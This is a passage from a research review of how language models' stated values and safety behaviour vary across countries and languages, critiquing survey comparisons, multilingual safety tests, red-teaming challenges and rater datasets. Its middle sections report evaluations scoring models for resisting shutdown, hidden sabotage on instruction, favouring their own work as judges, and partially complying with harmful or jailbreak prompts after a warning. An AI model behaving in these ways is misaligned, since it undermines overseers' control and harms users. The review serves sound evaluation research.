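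A model that ignored its instructions and always gave the 20-country average would score exactly 1 on this ratio for every country. The tested models scored below 1, and so did worse than this fixed answer, for 15 of the 20 countries. They scored above 1 for the other five, but only barely for Japan, India and Spain.

The language rule also limits what the American result shows. No other mainly English-speaking country was included, so the models might match Britain or Australia just as well. Portugal represented Portuguese, although most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil. The published scores came from Hofstede's website or, for countries missing there, from The Culture Factor. The Culture Factor switched to Minkov's individualism scores in 2023, so the benchmark may mix two definitions of individualism.

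#### Ranking WVS countries by how WEIRD they are

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) used the latest WVS wave, with 66 countries. It compared the full spread of answers, so a model that always chose the middle option would not match a country split between two extremes. It then ranked the countries by similarity to each model and checked whether that ranking agreed with the countries' rankings on each of the five WEIRD traits. The table gives this agreement as Kendall's tau.

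| National trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Educated | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Industrialised | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Rich | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Democratic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Democracy predicted similarity best for every model, while wealth predicted it only weakly, with a tau of 0.17. Tau is usually smaller than an ordinary correlation, but even after conversion the figure is only about 0.26, which conflicts with the correlation of 0.85 that Atari and colleagues found with national income. The two teams used different models and different measures of similarity, and either difference could explain the conflict. This disagreement is a good reason not to name one national trait as the cause of the resemblance.

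Zhou and colleagues also averaged the five traits into one WEIRD score, which has the weaknesses already described for the similar score in Many Labs 2. The distance between models and people fell as this score rose, with a slope of −0.91 for GPT-3.5 and −0.66 for BLOOM. Zhou and colleagues attribute BLOOM's weaker lean towards WEIRD countries to its training data, which covers 46 languages. This is plausible, but BLOOM also differs from GPT-3.5 in its developer, size and later training.

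#### Eleven countries with volunteer translators

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) put 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the WVS to ten models in 11 languages. They included a country only if it appeared in both sets of human data and they had first-language speakers to correct the translations. According to the study's 2025 preprint, they varied the prompts and repeated each one 12 times, for a total of 332,640 responses.

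All ten models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, the four richest of the eleven countries compared. The others were Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Russia and Turkey. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of culture from that of wealth, though Japan's inclusion suggests that the models don't simply lean towards the West.

Naming a nationality in the prompt brought the answers closer to those of that country's population than switching to its language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English. Luther and Brown found a similar pattern for China: switching from English to Chinese reduced the models' total distance by 15%, while asking in English for a Chinese perspective reduced it by 30%. A researcher who represents a country only by prompting in its language may therefore underestimate how far the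 model can adapt.

#### Every country, but one answer per language

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, used every country in the WVS and the European Values Study. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable 13 actions are, such as divorce and tax evasion, and repeated each question ten times in each language the surveys used. For multilingual countries, they weighted the answers in each language by its share of the country's questionnaires. Nigeria's weights, for example, are about 55% for English, 28% for Hausa, 14% for Yoruba and 3% for Igbo.

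The model's answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also understated the differences between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries. But this design can't show whether the model distinguishes between countries that share a language. It uses the same Spanish answers for Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Peru, so the model appears to treat them as identical even if it would distinguish them when told where a user lives.

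*Clash of Languages* (2026) tested more directly whether language effects follow national values. It compared shifts in models' political neutrality across 16 languages with WVS answers and found no significant correlation on any of 11 topics. With so few languages and a correction for testing 11 topics, a correlation had to reach about 0.67 to be significant. The result is therefore evidence against a very close match between language and national values, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

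A long list of countries can still omit the one a researcher needs. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a Polish model but substitutes Slovak respondents for Poles, partly because the two countries are neighbours on the Inglehart–Welzel map. But the survey question is about religion, and two countries can be close on a map based on ten indicators while differing on one of them. Polish responses were available in the European Values Study, which Vicario and colleagues used.

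### Three assumptions behind the comparisons

All these studies treat a model's survey answers as a sign of something lasting about the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind this approach on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models.

#### Stability

The first assumption is that a model gives much the same answers when only the presentation changes. Khan and colleagues tested models on 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers varied between countries with a standard deviation of 0.114, and the changes in presentation often moved the models' answers by more than that. A model's answers could therefore appear closer to a different country's just because a researcher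 reversed the order of the options.

Khan and colleagues also tested choices that don't mention values. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and the models rated 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's dimensions. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first shifted their preferences strongly on long-term orientation (an effect of 0.77) and hardly at all on power distance (0.015). Telling the model to act as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach had a sizeable effect on individualism (0.29). Khan and colleagues call this change of role trivial, which is debatable, since a coach and a manager may reasonably want different things from a letter. Even so, the models' preferences appear much more stable on some dimensions than on others.

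#### Whether one dimension predicts another

The second assumption matters most for choosing countries. If a model resembles Americans on individualism, a researcher may assume it also resembles them on other values, and so test only one or two dimensions.

Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from its assigned countries. They grouped countries with similar scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller combination of dimensions. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, from about 0 for chance to 1 for identical groups. With only one or two dimensions, agreement with the six-dimension grouping was close to chance. It rose above 0.8 only when the combination included most of the six.

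The published scores for real countries showed much the same pattern, as expected of dimensions derived by factor analysis. Researchers can't assume that two similarly individualist countries have similar attitudes to uncertainty, and the same caution applies to a model.

The experiment tests the assumption only indirectly, however. It examines whether some of the dimensions group countries in the same way as all six, not whether a model that is close to Indonesians on one dimension is also close to them on another. The high agreement at the end is partly a product of the method, since grouping countries by five of the six dimensions is bound to give similar results to using all six. Because each model represented different countries, differences between models are also confounded with differences between countries.

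Vicario and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though from a single model. On divorce, abortion and homosexuality, GPT-4o-mini's answers stayed near those of WEIRD populations in every language. On bribery, tax evasion and fare dodging, it was stricter than people in most countries. On political violence, it was generally more permissive than people anywhere, and its answers varied more between countries than people's did. No single population fits all three results, so generalising from the answers on divorce alone would have been misleading.

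#### Whether prompts can make a model represent a country

The third assumption is that a model told to answer as, say, an Indonesian will answer like Indonesians. Khan and colleagues compared the distance between models' and people's answers with the typical distance between the answers of people from two different countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the first distance was 6.14 times the second. A prompt that software had optimised on half of the human answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. They concluded that people from another country would be a better substitute for Indonesians than a model answering as an Indonesian.

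This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because averaging removes much of the variation found in individual answers. If 20% of the variance lies between countries, a real citizen's answers would be about √(0.80/(2 × 0.20)) = 1.4 times as far from their own country's average as two national averages are from each other. If the share is 10%, the figure is about 2.1. The models' 1.94 falls within that range, so with the better prompt they may have been no further from the average than an ordinary person is. The first figure, 6.14, is much too high for this explanation. The difference between the two figures also shows that the choice of prompt can determine whether a model appears to represent a country at all.

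### Answer format and missing answers

Most of these tests make the model pick an option from a list, a practice that *Break the Checkbox* (2025) challenges. Khan and colleagues showed the risk by retesting a widely discussed finding. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others when Khan and colleagues offered four options, each favouring one country, but when they added a neutral fifth option, it chose that option for every pair of countries.

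The neutral answer isn't necessarily the model's true position, because developers may have trained the model to answer neutrally whenever it can. Some real decisions also don't allow neutrality. The forced choice might predict how a model would allocate scarce medicine, for example, while the neutral answer might better predict what it says in conversation. A researcher should report both answers.

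Models also sometimes give no usable answer. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, 93.5% of all replies were valid, but only about 76% of GPT-3.5's were, and the questions with the fewest valid replies concerned national pride and abortion. If a model skips the most divisive questions, its answers to the rest will tend to look equally close to every country's. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, refusal rates ranged from 0.8% to 20.8%.

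Some valid answers are meaningless as well. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked GPT-4 how important leisure is without telling it to answer as a person. It sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", with the explanation that an AI doesn't need leisure. Averaging the two would give a moderate score that describes neither people nor the model. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté excluded all answers to prompts without that instruction from their main analysis, although most earlier studies had relied on such answers.

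### Stated values and safe conduct

A careful survey comparison can show which of the tested populations a model's stated answers most resemble, for a particular prompt and set of questions. The finding that models' answers lean towards those of rich, democratic countries is credible because it appears across different models, surveys and measures. The exact ranking of countries is much less reliable. Researchers can make it more reliable by varying the order and format of the answer options, and by including several countries that share a language or level of wealth.

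Even a perfect ranking would not show how the model treats people in those countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* advises caution in generalising from survey answers to other uses. When answering a survey, a model might say that children should obey their parents, but still encourage the Indonesian daughter to take the job overseas because she asked for help with an application and never mentioned obedience.

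Zhou and colleagues tried to connect survey answers to harm by having three models judge whether each answer violated human rights. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the violation rate was 11.9% for GPT-4 and 15.6% for BLOOM, and they concluded that less WEIRD models carry a greater risk. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-3.5 leaned most towards WEIRD countries but had almost the same rate as Qwen (13.9% and 14.0%), and it had the highest rate under the Southeast Asian declaration. The judges also disagreed with human checkers in about 9% of cases, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models. In addition, the "violations" were only survey answers, such as agreeing that a man who can't father children isn't a real man.

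One of their examples better illustrates why resembling a population and being safe for it are different goals. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never", as did 91% of respondents in New Zealand but only 23% in Tajikistan. Its answer therefore counts as a poor match for Tajikistan, but a closer match would hardly make the model safer for a Tajik woman with a violent husband. A researcher has to send the model her request to find out what it would tell her.

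## Testing a model's behaviour in different national settings and languages

The Indonesian daughter can tell a chatbot where she lives through local details in her story, the language she writes in, or a plain statement such as "I am from Indonesia". Three studies from 2026 used these kinds of cues to test models in 10 to 16 countries or languages. Each used a different rule to select its sample, and none included Indonesia.

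### Twelve national settings in English

Most tests of a model's behaviour don't specify a country. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, compared such tests with versions set in 12 countries. They tested 13 models for six kinds of misbehaviour: resisting shutdown, encouraging a user's delusions, political bias, carrying out hidden sabotage on instruction, favouring their own work when acting as a judge, and implicit stereotyping. An automated pipeline did most of the work:

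1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote scenarios for each behaviour and country, set at work, in health care or in a family.
2. Gemini 3 Flash played the user in a conversation with the model under test.
3. Gemini 3 Flash then read the conversation and scored the misbehaviour from 1 (absent) to 10 (strongly present).

Each model had nine conversations per behaviour and country, and another nine with no country specified. The table gives the largest gaps between conversations that specified a country and those that didn't.

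| Model and behaviour | Score with no country | Average over 12 countries | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, political bias | 8.78 | 2.72 | 6.06 (5.32 to 6.78) |
| Kimi K2, sabotage | 4.67 | 8.31 | −3.65 (−6.22 to −0.98) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, political bias | 5.56 | 2.42 | 3.14 (0.67 to 5.53) |
| Grok 4.3, political bias | 8.00 | 5.01 | 2.99 (0.97 to 4.42) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, favouring itself | 5.44 | 8.01 | −2.56 (−5.15 to −0.05) |
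| GPT-4o, stereotyping | 2.89 | 5.45 | −2.56 (−4.29 to −0.49) |

Ayad and colleagues conclude that testing a model on scenarios that name no country is a poor guide to how it behaves in a national setting. This is well supported for political bias, where 11 of the 13 models scored higher when the scenario named no country. It is less clear for the other behaviours. The interval for the gap between scores with and without a named country excludes zero in only 14 of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour, and chance alone would produce about four. Five of the 14 concern political bias.

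Nine conversations are also too few to compare individual countries. The published intervals suggest that an average of nine scores often has a standard error of about one point. If so, 12 countries with identical true scores would still spread over about 3.3 points from highest to lowest. The most variable model, Kimi K2, had an average spread of 4.56 points, much of which could be noise. Differences between developers were much larger. For example, Anthropic's models averaged 1.09 on sabotage and DeepSeek's averaged 8.93.

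#### Better behaviour or a weaker test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 for political bias when no country was specified and 1.2 when the scenarios were set in Egypt. The model may be more even-handed about Egyptian politics, but the scenarios also differed in content. Those without a country tended to involve the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while the localised ones brought in religion and colonial history. The Egyptian scenarios may therefore have put less pressure on the model to take sides. The pipeline also included the country in the judge's instructions, and the judge may fail to detect a slanted account of a dispute about which it has little information.

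Researchers could separate these explanations fairly easily. They could instruct a model to be politically biased and run it through every country's scenarios. If it scores 9 in the American scenarios and 3 in the Egyptian ones, the Egyptian test is weak. They could also have the judge score the same conversation with and without the country named in the judge's instructions, or have Egyptians read the conversations.

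Ayad and colleagues asked sixty annotators, five from each country, to read 31 short vignettes each, written for this check, and say whether the AI showed the behaviour fully, partly or not at all. The automated judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the majority of a country's annotators 67.7% of the time, and the researchers found that automated judges tend to understate differences between countries. The check was also easier than the judge's real task, which was to score whole conversations on a ten-point scale.

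Annotators from the same country often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54 in Nigeria but only 0.10 in France. With so little agreement, a different group of five French annotators could easily have produced different majority labels, so a mismatch between the judge and "the French view" may mean little.

Pakistani, Filipino and Nigerian annotators were stricter than the others about stereotypes. But each country's annotators read different vignettes, so this isn't firm evidence that their standards differ. In one vignette, for example, a chatbot agreed to help keep a log of *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation for illness. To compare standards, all 60 annotators would have to judge some of the same vignettes.

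#### What an English-only rule leaves out

The 12 countries are the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany, France, India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Nigeria, Uganda and Egypt. Ayad and colleagues chose them as major English-speaking countries, though Germany, France and Egypt qualify only if second-language speakers count. An advantage of this rule is that translation can't explain any of the differences. The list also covers Africa and South Asia better than most AI studies do.

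But it excludes all of Latin America and East Asia. It also uses English prompts, which would be unusual in several of the countries it includes. Most Egyptians, for example, would describe a family problem to a chatbot in Arabic, and the minority who would use English aren't typical. Ayad and colleagues acknowledge that English prompts may pull a model towards American values. Their results therefore describe how models respond to English speakers in these places, and a model could behave quite differently if given the same story in Arabic or Urdu.

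### Sixteen languages and one safety instruction

Fukui's simulations used the language of the conversation as the main sign of culture. Ten AI agents lived in a residential facility under an authority figure, while scripted events over 15 turns put growing pressure on them to accept mistreatment. Fukui varied how many agents received an alignment instruction, which told them to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people. Fukui then used text markers and keyword lists to calculate an index of harmful group behaviour, counting private thoughts and sexual content as bad signs and protective remarks as good ones.

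The first study, which ran 150 simulations on Llama 3.3 70B, produced the opposite results in English and Japanese. As the number of instructed agents increased from zero to ten, the index fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. Fukui attributes this to the kind of protective remarks agents made. About 89% of those in Japanese were general appeals to group harmony, with or without the instruction, compared with 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person or proposed a change of rules.

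Fukui then repeated the experiment in 16 languages, chosen to cover six writing systems and Hofstede individualism scores from 18 to 91. The index rose in eight languages and fell in the other eight. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures for the size of these changes, so the table shows both. The last column is the average index with ten instructed agents minus the average with none.

| Language | Individualism score | Change as listed | Change from the averages |
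|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91 | −2.49 | −1.03 |
| Dutch | 80 | +1.87 | +0.19 |
| Italian | 76 | +1.52 | +0.01 |
| French | 71 | +1.23 | +0.44 |
| Swedish | 71 | −0.72 | −0.13 |
| German | 67 | −0.58 | −0.35 |
| Polish | 60 | −0.47 | −0.51 |
| Spanish | 51 | −0.39 | −1.04 |
| Japanese | 46 | +0.77 | +0.21 |
| Russian | 39 | −1.83 | −0.69 |
| Arabic | 38 | +0.69 | +0.12 |
| Turkish | 37 | −1.64 | −0.27 |
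| Portuguese | 27 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Thai | 20 | +0.31 | +0.05 |
| Chinese | 20 | +0.28 | +0.33 |
| Korean | 18 | +0.15 | +0.17 |

The averages are probably correct, because they reproduce the standardised difference between the two groups of languages that Fukui reports elsewhere (2.66). The listed changes for English and Japanese instead match results from the first study. Based on the averages, every rise is smaller than half a point, and the Italian one is almost zero. The even split therefore looks more like help in some languages and little effect in others than like help in eight and harm in eight. This is consistent with Fukui's own regression, which showed no significant rise in the first group.

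The rises also don't mean that harmful content increased. Sexual content fell by about the same amount in both groups, and protective remarks increased slightly in both. The groups differed because agents in one wrote more private thoughts, such as remarks in brackets. Fukui reads these as a sign of withdrawal and inner conflict, but an agent that privately notes its discomfort hasn't necessarily behaved worse.

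Fukui sorted the languages by the direction of their change, which guarantees that the two groups differ, so the split needs an independent check. The later simulations, in which three, five or seven agents had the instruction, provide one. As the number of instructed agents rose from three to seven, the index moved in the predicted direction in 12 of the 16 languages, but the average difference between the groups was only about 0.2, roughly the size of its standard error.

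#### One dimension for selection, another for the correlation

Individualism didn't predict which languages would benefit. Its correlation with the change in the index, calculated from the averages, is about −0.27, far from significant for 16 languages. Fukui instead emphasises the correlation with power distance (r = 0.474, p = 0.064). The abstract connects this figure with the split between the two groups of languages, but according to the results section it concerns a different index, the *dissociation index*. This index rises when agents express both private thoughts and protective remarks, and it rose with the instruction in every language except German.

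Fukui turned to power distance after seeing the first batch of results, in which the dissociation index correlated with power distance at 0.56 and with individualism at less than 0.3. Seventeen minutes before starting the second batch, he registered a prediction that the correlation with power distance would exceed 0.3. This was better than presenting power distance as the original hypothesis. But the second correlation uses the same 16 languages, so it can't show that the pattern would hold in others, and its confidence interval includes zero.

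Fukui chose languages for their spread on individualism, which made them a poor test of power distance because countries that score high on one usually score low on the other. A better set would include more exceptions, such as France, which scores 71 on individualism and 68 on power distance. It would also include more language families, since Fukui tested no languages from sub-Saharan Africa and none related to Indonesian or Telugu.

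#### One country per language

Fukui gave each language the score of the country that presumably supplied most of its training text, using the United States for English and Brazil for Portuguese. But the individualism score listed for Portuguese is Portugal's 27, not Brazil's 38. If Fukui made the same mistake for power distance, it would barely affect the correlation with that dimension, since Portugal scores 63 and Brazil 69.

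Other choices of country matter more. Spanish is given Spain's score of 51, although more Spanish speakers live in Mexico, which scores 30. English could have been given India's score of 48. Even the right country's score would only roughly describe the text a model learned from, because the people who write online in a language are not a representative sample of a country. A researcher could at least repeat the correlation with each plausible country and see whether the result holds.

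Fukui also acknowledges a simpler explanation for the Japanese result. The alignment instruction was in English in every simulation, so agents speaking Japanese had to follow an instruction in a foreign language. The studies did not test the same instruction in Japanese. Claude translated the other materials, and no native speakers reviewed the translations. Fukui checked whether languages with less training text fared worse, but splitting the languages by amount of text matched the two groups in only 10 of 16 cases.

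#### Three model families

The last study repeated the English and Japanese comparison on two more models, with ten simulations per condition. The table gives standardised differences between groups where all ten agents had the instruction and groups where none did.

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

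The English result for Qwen and both new Japanese results could be due to chance. The Japanese reversal recurred in fresh simulations with Llama (+0.53), so it may be a real feature of that model. But for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, the instruction did not increase protective remarks by 20%, the minimum Fukui had set for a working test. In Japanese, GPT-4o-mini made about a quarter fewer of them. All 16 languages were tested only on Llama, so the even split could be quite different on a current model. The safest lesson from the four studies is to test a safeguard in every language and model where it will be used, because a country score can't yet predict where it will fail.

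### Ten countries and a survey benchmark

The third study, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), comes closest to the Indonesian daughter's problem. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas, including one about an eldest child who has a career opportunity abroad while ageing parents need support. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

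The audit tested separately two signs of where a user lives: the language of the prompt and a stated country. For nine countries, the models received each dilemma in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The American version was in English with no country stated. The audit collected 840 replies in total.

To audit the advice that AI models give, Jeripity Venkata chose countries on five continents that differed widely on an *anchor*, a score from 1 to 5 meant to show how individualist their people are. The anchor is the average of five World Values Survey (WVS) questions. The audit then subtracted the anchor for the relevant question from the score for the advice. The average difference was +0.76, which Jeripity Venkata interpreted as a sign that the models are more individualist than the people they advise.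 Nigeria had the largest difference (+1.85). Japan had the only negative one (−0.43), and Jeripity Venkata concluded that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded.

The table compares the anchor with Hofstede's original individualism scores, using West Africa's score for Nigeria. The last column shows the average score for the advice across all versions of the dilemmas.

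| Country | Audit's anchor | Hofstede's score | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.07 | 46 | 3.7 |
| United States | 3.52 | 91 | 4.2 |
| Germany | 3.38 | 67 | 4.2 |
| South Korea | 3.33 | 18 | 3.9 |
| Mexico | 3.32 | 30 | 3.7 |
| Brazil | 2.98 | 38 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 2.73 | 39 | 4.0 |
| China | 2.55 | 20 | 3.7 |
| India | 2.08 | 48 | 3.0 |
| Nigeria | 1.94 | 20 | 3.9 |

The two orderings have a rank correlation of only about 0.43. South Korea is last on Hofstede's list but fourth on the audit's, while India drops from third to ninth. A researcher who wanted to test the two extremes would choose the United States and South Korea from Hofstede's list, but Japan and Nigeria from the audit's. A high place for Japan is plausible, since the revised individualism scores put it about level with the United States, but the audit puts it well above the United States because of the questions it uses.

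#### What the anchor measures

Four of the five questions appear to be mislabelled. The table compares the audit's labels with the wording in the survey's latest questionnaire.

| Question | Audit's label | What the survey asks |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in your life |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing |
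| Q71 | Authority | How much confidence you have in the government |
| Q75 | Gender | How much confidence you have in universities |

The scores fit the survey's wording much better than they fit the labels. On "authority", China has the lowest possible score and Mexico the highest, which is what one would expect for trust in government but would be strange for deference. On "divorce", Japan has the maximum of 5.00 and Germany only 2.35. Japan's score fits a question about respect for authority, since very few Japanese respondents want more of it, but makes little sense for divorce.

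This undermines the comparisons by topic. The largest differences were on women's careers after marriage (+1.85) and arranged marriage (about +1.8), but the audit seems to have compared advice on these topics with opinions about universities and authority. For the eldest child with ageing parents, it apparently used opinions about male executives.

The scale is a problem even if the labels are right. According to the audit, a country scores 5.00 when its average reaches the end of the question's answer scale. That would require every respondent to choose the same extreme answer. More likely, 5.00 went to the country with the highest average. An anchor of 5 would then mean "more individualist than any other country", while a 5 for advice means "strongly individualist". Subtracting the anchor from the advice score doesn't measure how far the advice is from local values, so the figure of +0.76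 has no clear meaning.

#### What the advice shows

The advice scores, which don't depend on the anchor, show that Japanese users received advice about as individualist as Chinese and Mexican users did. This suggests that the models didn't treat Japan as unusually collectivist and that its negative difference comes mainly from its very high anchor. India stands out more, because the advice its users received was close to the balanced midpoint of 3. In every other country the models leaned towards individualism, and the average scores were within about half a point of one another.

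These scores also have weaknesses. Two AI judges rated the advice, with no human raters, and their scores correlated at only 0.58. Both judges knew which country the user came from, so they may have applied a different standard to each country. Google Translate produced the non-English versions. Nigeria's version was in English, and a third of the replies for Nigeria were to prompts that gave no sign of the country. The average score fell from 4.2 to 3.8 when the prompt named the country.

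Using the local language as well as naming the country made little difference. It moved Claude's advice 0.14 points towards collectivism and Gemini's 0.14 points towards individualism, but neither shift was significant after correcting for testing three models. Such small shifts give no reason to expect a language to affect every model in the same way, which fits Fukui's finding that the Japanese reversal was specific to one model.

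### Official tests in which membership decided the sample

Governments have run larger multilingual tests and chose the languages mainly based on who took part. The best documented is a joint exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also participated.

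Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The ten languages were English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes wanted some languages with a lot of digital text and some with little, but they also needed fluent speakers on their own staff. That is why the list includes Cantonese but not Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Portuguese or Russian. It covers languages with little digital text better than many academic benchmarks do, but an average over the ten doesn't represent any clearly defined population.

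The institutes gave two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, about 700 prompts per language. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to bypass its safeguards). Fluent speakers checked whether each reply was acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, including in well-resourced languages such as Japanese and Mandarin, but acceptability stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking.

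A simple count of refusals could miss some failures. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful help anyway. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid a direct "no", which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness. A judge that looks for an explicit refusal could therefore mark a safe reply in Korean as a failure.

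The small gaps between languages are hard to interpret. Most results come from a single run, and each language had its own small group of raters, so a stricter Malay rater would make the models look less safe in Malay. The prompts were mostly translations from English, some with English names left in. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a follow-up on AI agents, still had participants translate English data into eight languages, but it used two AI judges instead of one.

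In late 2024, the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The challenge started from local concerns. Over 350 people from nine Asian countries, including Indonesia, took part, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). They looked for biased stereotypes in four models. These were Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

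IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that the red-teamers helped to identify the three most important kinds of bias in each country before testing began. The organisers also recommend consulting local people about what counts as harmful. Local input makes the test more relevant to Indonesia than a translated American list would be, but it also makes countries harder to compare, because a model that fails more often in Indonesia than in Japan may have faced harder questions there. Giving every country a shared set of prompts as well as a local set would allow conclusions about each country and comparisons between them.

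The participants weren't typical users either. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), the six who travelled from Japan to the workshop in Singapore came from universities, a national research centre, the country's AI safety institute and an industry association. They were well placed to find failures, but the number they found doesn't measure how often an ordinary Japanese user would encounter one. An exercise limited to Asia also can't establish whether the same models are safer in Kenya or Peru.

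A later round included more countries, with over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, but it tested a different risk, whether AI applications leak data (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026). Its results therefore can't show whether the stereotypes found in 2024 have become less common.

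## Safety ratings by people in different countries

Developers use human ratings to train models and to decide which outputs count as unsafe. A model rated mostly by people from a few similar countries can therefore pass its safety tests and still offend or harm users elsewhere.

Saakyan and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by re-analysing the eight datasets they had found, all of which report raters' demographic traits and countries.

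### How the datasets chose their raters

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the eight. It recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries through an online survey panel. The raters scored 4,554 English social media comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. *D3CODE* sorted the countries into eight regions of two to four countries each, loosely following a United Nations grouping. In every region, men and women could each make up no more than 60% of raters, and at least 15% of raters had to be 50 or older. At least three people from each region rated every comment, so differences between regions can't be due to raters seeing different comments.

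The choice of countries was a compromise between cultural variety and what the panel could supply. The panel supplied only 43 South Koreans and 57 Qataris, and recruitment in Eastern Europe stopped because of the war in Ukraine. Davani and colleagues warn against assuming the countries represent their regions. All raters had to say they read English well, which makes the Egyptian and Vietnamese raters unusual in their own countries. Oddly, raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. People who had just told a recruiter their English was good may have been reluctant to admit confusion, in which case some of their ratings are guesses.

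Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people hold their own conversations with 21 language models and rate the replies. They recruited participants through the website Prolific, which could match samples to the census only in Britain and the United States. Elsewhere, Prolific's active workers were concentrated in Europe, so Kirk and colleagues ran 33 country studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of people. The full sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and every participant spoke English.

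Because PRISM's raters each judged their own conversations, a low safety score from Mexico could come from a strict rater or a worse reply. Regional preferences are also uncertain. One model, Mistral 7B, ranked seven places higher among African raters than overall, but Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people also disagreed widely about which model was best. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), people from ten countries judged AI-generated images for stereotypes and other faults, but each national group judged a different set of images, so differences in their scores could likewise come from the raters or the images.

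A newer dataset, Community Alignment, avoids part of this problem. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, and 66% of the comparisons were in languages other than English. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. The dataset also deliberately offers raters varied replies, because models' usual replies are too alike to give raters much chance to show what they prefer. But people can rate the same replies only if they read the same language, so these shared ratings are more useful for comparing people who share a language than for comparing people in Jakarta with people in Chicago.

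The table covers the eight datasets in the re-analysis. The counts of raters are those Saakyan and colleagues report.

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Countries | Did groups judge the same items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of comments | 4,309 | 21, by residence | Yes |
| Severity | How upsetting 66 harmful topics are | 1,416 | 8, by residence | Yes |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot replies | 1,303 | 69, by birth | No |
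| CREHate | Hatefulness of posts | 1,039 | 5, by nationality | Yes |
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | 636 | 50 by birth, but all lived in Britain or the United States | Yes, but not balanced by country |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 16, by longest residence | Yes, but 97% of raters were from one cultural zone |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 10, by birth | No |
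| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | United States and India, by residence | Yes |

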